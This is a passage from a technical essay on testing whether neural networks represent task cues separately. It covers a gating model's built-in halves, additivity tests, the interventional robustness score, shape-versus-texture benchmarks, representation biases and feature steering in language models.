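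The second doubt is serious for the cue study because a linear search could find separate cues in a network that has learned nothing. The cues arrive on separate input digits, and a layer with random weights can preserve them well enough for a linear map to separate them. In Multi-4, the four sensory cues vary along three independent directions, the four motor cues along three, and the stimuli along four, ten in total. If the 56 units listed for MLP_2 are spread evenly over its four hidden layers, each layer has fourteen, which is enough to represent all ten directions. Before training, the sigmoids operate in the nearly straight middle part of their curve, so the first layer would keep those directions almost intact.

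Ablating those directions after training would probably give a double dissociation too, since the network needs both cues and both enter at that layer. That result would mostly reflect the format of the input. Deeper layers are a better place to test, because the network could have combined the cues by then.

### The gating model's ready-made halves

The success pattern in Gate_2 did not require a search for the parts. Zhang and colleagues divided Dense1 into halves A and B when they designed the network, before seeing its activity. Their positive result is therefore stronger evidence than one from a learned map of similar quality.

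The comparison with MLP_2 is less fair, because it has no ready-made halves and the researchers scored its layers whole. Suppose they had done the same with Dense1. In the ideal gating model described earlier, switching from colour to shape changes half A from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 1 and leaves half B at 1, 1, 0, 0. The halves score 0 and 1, but for the eight units together

cosine = 2 / (√4 × √4) = 0.5

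Changing the finger cue also gives 0.5. A perfectly separated layer would therefore seem to respond equally to both cues, and it would count as entangled by the standard applied to MLP_2.

### What the wiring settles

In Multi-4, the stimulus passes through the first gate, Dense2, Dense3 and then the second gate. (In one sentence of the methods, the second gate takes its input from Dense2, which fits the smaller Multi-2 version, with one fewer layer between the gates.) Half B acts only at the second gate, so it cannot influence Dense2 or Dense3. The finger cue might still reach them through half A, because every unit in Dense1 receives both cues.

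The wiring alone therefore does not make Dense2 and Dense3 insensitive to the finger cue. But if half A ignores that cue, both layers receive the same numbers for every finger and must score 1, whatever they compute. Their high scores follow from the result for half A and add no further evidence. The scores also cannot support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the network passes the finger cue on in a more stable form, because that information skips both layers and joins the stimulus pathway after them. The colour/shape cue does act on these layers through the first gate, so their low sensitivity to it needs another explanation, such as the averaging over stimuli.

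In MLP_2, by contrast, both cues enter at the bottom. Information about the finger therefore has to pass through all four hidden layers in the middle and rich environments, so none of them can be invariant to the finger cue. Zhang and colleagues describe MLP_2's sensitivity to the motor cue as diffuse, but the wiring makes this almost unavoidable. Part of the difference between the two networks' profiles comes from where the cues enter, and would exist even if both networks separated the cues equally well.

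### What the gating model had to learn

The network still had to learn which cue to send to which half, but the design made one assignment easier. Half A acts on the raw stimulus, where it can remove an irrelevant colour or shape, and half B acts just before the response. If the cues were swapped, the network would have to carry both features through Dense2 and Dense3 and select the relevant one at the end.

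The scores are averages over 50 networks, and they suggest that most networks settled on the same assignment. If 25 of them had used the mirror image, both halves of the network would look moderately sensitive to both cues on average. The two mirror-image successes of the two-by-two test were therefore not equally likely in this design.

However, parts built into a network do not always specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two sub-networks of 100 units, each given its own picture of a digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or both even. The sub-networks needed to exchange only whether their digit was odd or even.

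One of their measures closely resembles cue sensitivity. They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and correlated a sub-network's activity across inputs. A specialised sub-network should give a high correlation when only the other sub-network's digit varies. By this measure, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks were present. With more connections, each sub-network's activity depended on both digits, even though each still received its own picture. Two other measures, based on retraining and on removing weights, gave broadly similar results.

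Halves A and B have no connections to each other, but they share all of their inputs, so their wiring encourages specialisation less than the separate pictures did in Béna and Goodman's sub-networks. This makes the division in Gate_2 more impressive as a result of learning. A later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), found that sub-networks specialise only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and do so more readily when resources are tight. The first finding fits the poor environment, where fixed pairs of cues put no pressure on the network to treat them separately and the division did not appear. The second suggests that larger networks might divide the work less cleanly than the tiny ones in the cue study.

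How the model combines the two halves seems to matter too. Concat_2 has the same two halves, but its half A responds less to the sensory cue. A gate has to change a lot to switch from passing colour to passing shape. In a concatenation model, the next layer can put large weights on half A's units, so a small change in those units may have the same effect. If so, the weaker response would not mean that Concat_2 uses the cue less or separates it less well.

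### Putting the networks on equal terms

A fairer comparison would apply the same search to both networks. The step that takes the least computation is to calculate cue sensitivity for each unit of MLP_2, which would reveal any groups of units that respond to only one cue. If there are none, the researcher could look for a rotation that separates the cues and, if that fails, a linear map with a low limit on its condition number. The search should try to separate the two cues rather than two whole tasks. The tasks "colour with index finger" and "colour with middle finger" share a component, so they would probably fail to dissociate, like DM1 and its delayed version, even in a perfectly compositional network.

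As with a classifier, the researcher should test the map on cue combinations left out of the fitting, and repeat the search on the untrained network and with shuffled cue labels. The researcher should also apply the same procedure to Dense1, pooling its units without labeling which half each belongs to. If the search recovers the two halves of Dense1 but finds no better separation in the deeper layers of MLP_2 than it did before training, that would be much stronger evidence that MLP_2 is entangled than whole-layer scores can provide.

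## Changing one cue and nothing else

Researchers can attribute a change in activity to a cue only if nothing else changed at the same time, however they score the change and wherever in the network they measure it. *Unintended cue learning*, which applies lessons from experimental psychology to deep learning, gives the example of rats that appeared to tell colours apart. The rats were relying on the smell of the paint, which changed with the colour, and they failed once the experimenters controlled for it.

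### Setting a cue and selecting for it

A researcher can set a cue by rewriting only that part of an input, or can select inputs that already have the cue from an existing collection. The two methods can give different results for the same network. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) use the example of a robot that learns from 3D-printed objects to explain why. If the printers produce certain shapes mostly in certain colours, selecting the red objects also selects for shape.

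Suppose there are 40 red cubes, 10 blue cubes, 10 red balls and 40 blue balls, and one unit in the robot's network is 1 for cubes and 0 for balls, whatever their colour. (These numbers are invented.) The unit averages 0.8 over the red objects and 0.2 over the blue ones, so it seems to respond strongly to colour. If the researcher instead repaints all hundred objects red, and then all of them blue, the average is 0.5 both times. The notation of causal inference marks the difference with "do":

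E[h | red] = 0.8, but E[h | do(red)] = 0.5

Repainting is not always possible, so Suter and colleagues estimate its result from the existing collection. They give an object more weight the rarer its colour is among objects of the same shape. Here 80% of the cubes are red but only 20% of the balls, so each red ball counts four times as much as each red cube, and the average over red objects becomes 0.5. This works only if the factors do not cause one another, the researcher has recorded the ones that vary together, and every combination occurs in the collection, because no weighting could make up for having no red balls.

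Zhang and colleagues set the cues directly by writing the input digits, so correlations between cues cannot bias the comparison in this way. But setting a cue can produce an input unlike any the network was trained on. In the poor environment, where colour always comes with the index finger, every single-cue change from a trained task produces a pairing that was absent from training, so the activity may change partly because the pairing is new.

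### Shape against texture

A photograph doesn't encode shape and texture separately, so it is much harder to change one without the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) investigated whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs, a common kind of image classifier) rely on shape or texture. They first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks recognised far fewer of these than people did, but the networks had not been trained on such pictures, so the result did not show that they relied on texture.

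The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two categories in an image, they chose the one that matched its shape 95.9% of the time. The classifier ResNet-50 did so only 22.1% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

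Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture cue in these images also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which they treat as suppressing local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling.

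However, these manipulations differ in strength and affect more than the cue they target. In a check on 800 images, the same kind of filter left about 52% of the texture, by the researchers' own measures, and reduced shape to about 80%. Shuffling left the texture measures unchanged but reduced shape to about 18%. A network could lose more accuracy after shuffling simply because shuffling removed more. Shuffling also breaks up the object's overall outline, so the 28% does not reflect local shape alone.

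Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, identify four problems with the style-transfer images and the way researchers score them:

- The cues are impure. The categories that networks recognised by shape in these images were largely the ones they also recognised from edges, but not from silhouettes. Success with the texture cue was partly related to success with pure shapes, which suggests that shape had leaked into the texture.
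- Nothing controls how strong each cue is. In an image that combines a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable.
- The usual score is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.
- The usual test considers only some of the possible answers. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes it appear to have recognised a cat.

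Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in twenty categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as honeycomb. Each image contains only one cue: either white contours on a black background or rearranged patches from inside the object. The researchers compared the old and new images, testing the networks with the full list of possible answers:

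| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of people | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement between people (kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average accuracy of CNNs | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

In the old images, people could identify the texture less than half the time and often disagreed about it, which supports the complaint about recognisability. Their strong preference for shape may partly reflect how hard the texture was to see. Part of the improvement must come from Kim and colleagues' choice of categories that are easy to identify from a single cue.

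Kim and colleagues also replace the ratio with a separate score for each cue. An image scores 1/r if the correct answer is r-th on the network's ranked list, and the network's score for shape or texture is the average over the images. They call this score sensitivity, but it measures how well a network recognises things from one cue, not how much its activity changes. A standard ResNet-50 scores almost the same for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), whereas the old images suggested a strong preference for texture.

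Adversarial training shows why separate scores matter. It teaches a network to resist tiny changes to an image that are designed to fool it. In the most heavily trained version of ResNet-50, the share of shape answers on the old images was 74%, compared with 22% for the standard version. But on the new images, its shape score was 0.43 and its texture score was 0.50, both lower than the standard version's. It had not become better at recognising shapes, even though its share of shape answers was much higher.

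REFINED-BIAS never puts the cues in conflict, so it measures what a network can do with each cue alone, not which cue the network follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking that it gave the results they expected, for example that training methods meant to encourage shape would increase the preference for shape. All four such groups of methods did so significantly. When the researchers used less distinctive categories, none of the four effects was significant, and adversarial training, which they had expected to make no difference, had a significant effect. The findings therefore depend on the choice of categories, and a benchmark's agreement with expectations is weak evidence that the expectations were right.

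The problem with ratios also applies to halves A and B of the gating model. Suppose the sensory cue changes half A four times as much as the motor cue does. The changes could be 0.8 and 0.2, or they could be 0.008 and 0.002, in which case A hardly responds to either cue. A researcher should report both amounts, not only the half's selectivity.

### A cue that changes the task

Changing only the task cue may still change too much, because the cue determines which task the network is supposed to do. Sternberg warns against this in the 2003 chapter on separate modifiability. To find the parts of a process, an experimenter should vary how the parts work while keeping the set of operations the same. If a change adds or replaces an operation, the experimenter is comparing two tasks and has to assume which operations they share.

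Sternberg's example is an experiment by Merabet and colleagues (2003), in which people felt patterns of raised dots and judged either their roughness or the distance between them. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's touch area impaired the roughness judgements but had little effect on the distance judgements. Stimulation of the visual area did the reverse. This is a double dissociation between two tasks, but each task includes moving the fingers, forming an impression, extracting the relevant property and turning it into a number. Any of these steps might differ between the tasks, and the results do not show whether either task has separable parts.

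Like the instruction to judge roughness or distance, the colour/shape cue changes the judgement while the stimulus stays the same. When half A responds to this cue, it shows that the network treats the two tasks differently at that point, but not that it performs either task by combining a component for the feature with a component for the finger. Zhang and colleagues have to compare tasks because they want to know what tasks share, but the comparison does not test their assumption about which operations each task contains.

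Sternberg also describes a case where evidence for separate parts emerged even though the task had probably changed, so a change of task weakens such evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Pinel and colleagues (2001) asked people to judge whether a number, written in digits or in words, was above or below 65. Nine brain regions responded to the notation but little to how close the number was to 65, and seven did the reverse. Switching from digits to words raised activity in some of the nine regions and lowered it in others, which suggests that people used different processes to read the two notations.

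One remedy is to give each factor more than two settings and check that every switch affects the same parts. Multi-4 already allows this because its four sensory cues give six possible switches. If half A carries the relevant feature, all six switches should change half A and leave half B unchanged. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the switches, but they could use the same recordings to report each one separately.

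Changing a cue can also change the correct answer. Halves A and B never receive the stimulus, so their activity can't reflect the answer, but activity in the later layers might. The colour/shape cue leaves the answer unchanged for a red triangle or a blue circle, so if a layer's activity still changes for these stimuli, it doesn't depend only on the answer. The finger cue always changes the answer, so it needs a different control. The researcher can hold both cues fixed and change only the stimulus, so that the correct press switches from left to right, then measure how much of the layer's response to the finger cue resembles a general response to a changed answer.

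Zhang and colleagues always paired a trained task with an untrained one, so familiarity changes along with the cue. For one of their sets of eight training tasks, this rule also meant they could measure changes to only one of the two cues. Comparing trained tasks with each other would remove the difference in familiarity. If each cue appears in three of the twelve tasks in the rich environment, there are 24 single-cue changes between two trained tasks and 24 between a trained and an untrained task. Comparing these two groups would show how much of the effect comes from novelty. This comparison isn't possible in the poor environment, where any two trained tasks differ in both cues.

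### Effects that appear only when both cues change

One-at-a-time changes can also miss an effect altogether. Let a be 1 for the colour cue and 0 for the shape cue, and let b be 1 for the index finger and 0 for the middle finger. Suppose a unit computes "a and b", so that it is active only for colour with the index finger:

| Cues | a | b | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape, middle finger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
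| Colour, middle finger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape, index finger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour, index finger | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cue test should detect a conjunctive unit, such as one that responds only to colour with the index finger, but whether it does depends on the starting point. From colour with the index finger, changing either cue switches the unit off. From shape with the middle finger, changing either cue alone produces no response, so a researcher may conclude that the unit ignores both cues, even though changing both switches it on. A single sigmoid unit can behave this way. Suppose its weighted sum is −15 + 10a + 10b, where a is 1 for colour and 0 for shape, and b is 1 for the index finger and 0 for the middle finger. Its activation is then 0.99 for colour with the index finger and at most 0.01 for the other three combinations.

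Sternberg's additivity test detects such effects. If M(a, b) is the measurement for each combination of settings, two factors have additive effects when

M(1, 1) − M(0, 0) = [M(1, 0) − M(0, 0)] + [M(0, 1) − M(0, 0)]

When the equation holds, the effect of changing both cues equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone. It does not hold for the conjunctive unit, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The difference between the two sides is called the interaction.

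Sternberg uses the test for composite measures, to which several processes contribute. John Kounios, for example, recorded voltages from the scalps of 36 people as they listened to nouns and responded only to names of body parts. He varied whether a word was related in meaning to the word before it and how many times that earlier word had been repeated, since repetition makes a word seem to lose its meaning. If these two factors influence separate processes in the brain, their effects on the voltage should add up, because voltages from separate sources do.

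Between 600 and 800 milliseconds after the word, the effects of relatedness and repetition were 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts, and their interaction was 0.01 microvolts. The standard error of the interaction was 0.3 microvolts, so its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.6, nearly half the size of the smaller effect. Sternberg thinks this standard error is probably too large, in which case the evidence against an interaction is stronger. The two effects were also distributed very differently over the scalp, which suggests that they have different sources in the brain. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, however, the two factors interacted substantially. The same factors can therefore appear separate at one stage of processing and not at another, which is a reason to test each layer of a network individually.

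In a network, a researcher can apply the test to every unit in a layer at once. If one part of the layer depends only on the sensory cue and the rest only on the motor cue, then for any fixed stimulus the interaction must be zero in every unit, even if the activity is rotated or stretched. A clear interaction therefore shows, without a search, that none of the linear maps in the previous section can divide the layer completely into two such parts. The layer could still contain two such parts plus a remainder that depends on the combination of cues. Finding no interaction does not prove that the layer can be divided, because a unit that computes a + b has no interaction and still mixes the cues.

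Whether the effects of two cues add up also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives the weighted sum −4 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 before their cue is changed and 1 after. The sum is additive, but the unit's activation is 0.02 with neither change, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. Changing both raises the activation by 0.48, over twice the combined effect of the separate changes. Sternberg recommends undoing such a curve before testing for additivity when its form is known. For Dense1, testing the weighted sums would be pointless, because the layer computes them by adding the contributions of the two cues. Only in deeper layers could the sums fail the test.

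### The interventional robustness score

When there are more than two factors, testing each pair for interactions may still miss a problem that arises from several at once. Suter and colleagues designed the interventional robustness score (IRS) to find the largest disturbance that the other factors can cause. It applies to a feature, which can be one unit or a group of them, and works as follows:

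1. Choose the factor that the feature is supposed to carry, such as an object's size, and fix it at one value.
2. Average the feature over the settings of all the other factors. This is the reference.
3. Set the other factors to one particular combination and measure how far the feature moves from the reference.
4. Do this for every combination and keep the largest distance.
5. Repeat for every value of the chosen factor and average the largest distances, giving more weight to values that occur more often.
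6. Divide by the greatest distance the feature ever reaches from its overall average, and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols,

IRS = 1 − E_g[maxₙ d(m_g, m_gn)] / max d(m, m_gn)

where g is a value of the chosen factor, n a combination of the others, m_gn the feature's average value when all are set, m_g the reference for g, m the overall average and d a distance. A score of 1 means that the other factors never move the feature, and a score of 0 means no robustness.

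Step 4 takes the worst case because an average can hide a rare failure. If a robot's feature for shape is stable for 99 colours but changes sharply for the hundredth, the average disturbance is tiny, but the robot will drop objects of that colour. Changing all the other factors together also reveals cumulative effects. Five factors that each move the feature by 0.1 may look harmless one at a time but may move it by 0.5 together.

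Suter and colleagues tested five variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few features and rebuild it from them. Each model learned ten features from pictures of simple shapes that varied in form, size, orientation and position. One feature ranked in the top 18% by Eastwood and Williams's feature-importance score and in the top 33% by a score based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but it ranked in the bottom 4% by the IRS. The feature's average value changed almost linearly with size, which explains its high rank on the first two scores. But when size stayed the same, moving or turning the shape could change the feature's value considerably.

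The two types of score also ranked whole models differently. The model with the highest IRS came last on feature importance, and the model that came first on feature importance was fourth of five on the IRS. Suter and colleagues recommend using both types of score because they measure different things. A feature can predict size well overall and still be unreliable in some cases.

### Factors that usually occur together

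Most disentanglement scores assume that the factors are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, give the example of fruit. Anything shaped like a banana is probably yellow, so a classifier could often recover colour from a part of the network that encodes only shape. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network had mixed the two.

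Almudévar and Ortega therefore ask what the part reveals about colour once the shape is known. If Z is the part, Y the factor it should carry and Y′ the other factors, they require

I(Z; Y′ | Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. The part may reveal that a banana is probably yellow, but it must not help anyone tell a yellow banana from a green one. They combine this with similar conditions into two requirements. The part must be minimal, which means that it contains information only about its own factor, and sufficient, which means that it contains everything the input reveals about that factor. Minimality also excludes irrelevant details such as shadows, which researchers seldom have labels for.

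The training tasks in the cue experiment have the same kind of dependence. If each sensory cue in the rich environment comes with three of the four fingers, a classifier given only the sensory cue can guess the finger correctly a third of the time instead of a quarter. Accuracy slightly above chance in half A would then not be evidence of mixing. In the poor environment, the sensory cue determines the finger, which makes the conditional requirement useless. Once the sensory cue is known, the code can't add any information about the finger, so even the most thoroughly mixed code will pass.

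As with the other disentanglement scores, testing on all sixteen cue combinations keeps the test data from making the cues look related. Suter and colleagues show that when the factors are independent, as they are in a dataset that contains every combination exactly once, selecting inputs by a cue's value gives the same result as setting the cue to that value. The network may still have learned a code that mixes the cues during training.

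### Testing every combination

Multi-4 has only 256 possible inputs, so a researcher can record the network's response to all of them. For each stimulus, they can compare the 48 pairs of tasks that differ in one cue, and test for interactions in the 36 groups of four tasks that combine two sensory cues with two motor cues. They should average the pairs of trained tasks separately. A network trained on all sixteen tasks would be a useful control because it has seen every pairing of sensory and motor cues.

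The results should include the largest change as well as the average, because a conjunctive unit can have a low average. The next table compares three invented units that might all seem to carry the colour cue. Their activity is the same for every stimulus.

| Unit | Average change with finger cue | Largest change with finger cue | Largest interaction | IRS for the sensory cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
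| 1 for colour, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 for colour, plus 0.25 for index finger | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 for colour with index finger, otherwise 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The average change is the same for the last two units, although one mostly follows colour and the other is fully conjunctive. The IRS ranks the conjunctive unit higher because it takes the worst case over the fingers but averages over the four sensory cues, and the conjunctive unit never responds to three of them. Taking the worst case over the sensory cues too lowers the conjunctive unit's score to 0.2 and leaves the mostly-colour unit's at 0.75.

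The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, so researchers can't test all of them in larger problems. Suter and colleagues suggest that estimates usually work well for groups of one to three factors, and that dividing each factor into fewer levels reduces the data needed. But fewer levels also make the score less sensitive, and the test may miss a rare combination that causes trouble.

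## Whether the network uses what changed

Recording how a part of the network responds to every combination of cues does not show how that part affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) advises researchers to distinguish between the information they can recover from a network's activity and the information that later computations use. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, they have to remove or change it inside the network and check whether the output changes.

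The amount by which a part changes is an unreliable guide to its importance, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. Suppose three units all start at 0.8 and feed the same unit in the next layer (the numbers are invented):

| Unit that changes | Weight | Activation before and after | Similarity score | Change in the next unit's weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
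| 1 | 2 | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.90 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.8 to 0.74 | 0.999 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 |

Changing unit 1 or unit 3 gives the same similarity score, but only unit 1 affects the next layer. Unit 2 hardly changes, but it affects the next layer as much as unit 1 does.

### Easy and hard features

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether such mismatches arise in trained networks. They gave an MLP inputs of 32 binary digits and trained it to report two features, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The two features were independent, and the remaining 27 digits were noise.

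The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, where the two features serve the same role because the only remaining step is to compute one weighted sum for each output.

To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature, they predicted each unit's activation from the feature's value alone, using linear regression. The feature's share of the variance is

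share = 1 − E|h − h_f|² / E|h − m|²

where h is the layer's activity, h_f the activity predicted from the feature and m the average activity. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and calculated the share on another.

In *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%. Variance depends on squared distance, so for two-valued features that are equally common, a tenfold difference means the easy feature moves the activity about three times as far.

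Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear classifier can recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, and the activity for the intermediate steps may not vary with the final answer. The researchers therefore counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four digits. By this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in those that had learned both features together.

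Features present in 10% of the inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. But the bias does not always favour the easy feature. In pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour sooner. With dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, some optimizers produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for difficulty.

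### Pushing the activity along one direction

These shares of variance are correlations, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the activity they had identified controlled the answers in one of the trained networks. They took the activity pattern that the regression predicted when a feature was present and subtracted the pattern it predicted when the feature was absent. For every test input, they then shifted the network's activity by positive or negative multiples of this difference and let the network compute its outputs.

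A large enough push along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing any answer about the hard feature. A push along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, unless it was extremely large, and a smaller push was enough. The network therefore relied on the hard feature's 5%, and was more sensitive to movement in that direction than in the easy feature's.

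This suggests another explanation for MLP_2's weak response to the sensory cue. The network can take the finger straight from the input digits, but it has to combine the colour/shape cue with the stimulus to decide between left and right. The finger is the easier feature, so it may account for more of the activity even though the network needs both cues. Earlier sections traced the weak response to averaging over stimuli and to the layout of the responses. If difficulty also contributes, some of the imbalance would remain after researchers corrected for those two causes.

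How often a cue appears in training could have a similar effect. The middle environment of Multi-4 has seventeen distinct sets of eight training tasks in which shared cues link all the tasks. Only one set uses every cue exactly twice. In the others, some cues appear more often and may take up more of the activity for that reason alone.

Changing the score does not remove the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases when they compared networks using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, and the total Sobol index is also a share of variance. Methods that keep only the directions with the most variance are even riskier. In one of the two-feature networks, two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. The 90% threshold in Lindsey and Issa's first factorization measure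 could also miss an overlap with a feature that accounts for little variance.

Researchers also can't ignore size and treat every change as equally important. In a layer that feeds only two outputs, only movement along two directions can affect the answers, as the 2025 paper points out, and many of the other directions may carry only noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that explained variance and effect on behaviour need separate measurements. For the cue test, this means reporting both how much each part changes and how much that change alters the response.

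The 2025 paper also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each intermediate result decrypts to the right value. The computation may consist of reusable steps, but the encrypted numbers don't reveal them, and a cue-sensitivity test would find changes everywhere. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way because the method is very slow, but the example shows that a diffuse response to a cue doesn't rule out a compositional computation.

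### Features that respond to one concept and move several

In the two-feature network, each push changed only the answer it was meant to change. Pushes seem to be less selective in language models, even when individual features respond to only one concept.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 383,000 English sentences. They labelled each sentence for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and looked for the concepts with two tools.

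A linear probe is a trained classifier, like those in earlier sections, that uses only a weighted sum of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels. It converts a model's activation vector into a longer list of features, many of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, even where single units respond to many.

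On the usual scores, the autoencoders rated high for disentanglement and informativeness but low for completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a single feature might affect its own concept too little, but would not affect other concepts much.

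They tested this by steering. For each concept value, such as "science", they found the feature whose activation correlated best with it. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and let the model continue its computation. Probes on the final layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. (Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where separate effects are more likely to add up.)

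Let S_ij be the size of the change in value j when the researcher steers the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = S_ii / Σⱼ S_ij

independence of value i = S_ii / Σⱼ S_ji

Selectivity divides a feature's intended effect by the sum of its side effects on values of other concepts. Independence divides the effect of a value's own feature on that value by the sum of the effects that features for other concepts have on it. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news or fantasy. For example, if steering the science feature changes science by 2 and each of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by 0.5, its selectivity is 2/3.5, or 0.57. Both scores can exceed 1 because the intended effect is not part of the denominator.

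The table gives the mean scores for three types of autoencoder when science and positive sentiment were weakly correlated (0.1) in the training sentences. A Top-K autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features for each input, and a sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of inputs.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, selectivity | Pythia, independence | Gemma, selectivity | Gemma, independence |
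| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Raising the correlation to 0.9 increased some scores and lowered others. Across both settings, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and mean independence from 0.23 to 0.76. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so a typical side effect would be about half as large as the intended one. Selectivity reached 1.29 for the best features, so some concepts were fairly easy to control on their own.

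### Why additivity did not help

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the features hardly interacted. This did not make them selective, as an invented example shows:

| Feature steered | Change in positive sentiment | Change in past tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
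| Sentiment feature | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tense feature | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The effects add up exactly, but steering for sentiment still changes the tense. The unit computing a + b in the previous section also mixed its cues without any interaction between them.

Some of the additivity may follow from the method. The sparse shift autoencoders and the probes that measure the effects both operate on the final layer. Steering there adds a vector to the activity, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the result, so the effects of two steered features must be additive. The other autoencoders act on a middle layer, several layers before the probes, so their result is more informative.

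The low selectivity also needs some caution. Steering at five times the highest normal activation is very strong, and the side effects might be smaller at realistic levels. The probes were trained on ordinary activity and may have misjudged activity so far from normal, although on ordinary sentences each was accurate only for its own concept. Both scores are ratios, so they can be low because the intended effect is weak, as it could well be when only one of about ten features that carry a concept is steered. However, the researchers observed clear changes in unrelated concepts, which a weak intended effect can't explain.

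Another possibility is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the final probes. The effects became much larger, but selectivity fell slightly, so a poor choice of features does not seem to be the main reason. The study covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, so it doesn't show how often steering goes wrong in ordinary text.

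Cue sensitivity gives the same kind of evidence as the scores on which the autoencoders did well. It shows that a part responds to one cue, but not that changing the part would have only one effect. The low steering scores don't carry over to Gate_2, which is tiny and has a very different design, but they mean that someone has to test its halves directly.

### Passing at the input and failing inside

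In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) had already found a similar mismatch in image networks. They made pictures of eighteen classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A dax was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on other images, and trained a linear classifier to name the class from each network's final activity.

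In one test, which closely resembles a single-cue perturbation, the researchers generated pictures identical except for one property, such as shape, and checked whether the predicted name changed accordingly. The networks were right about 98% of the time.

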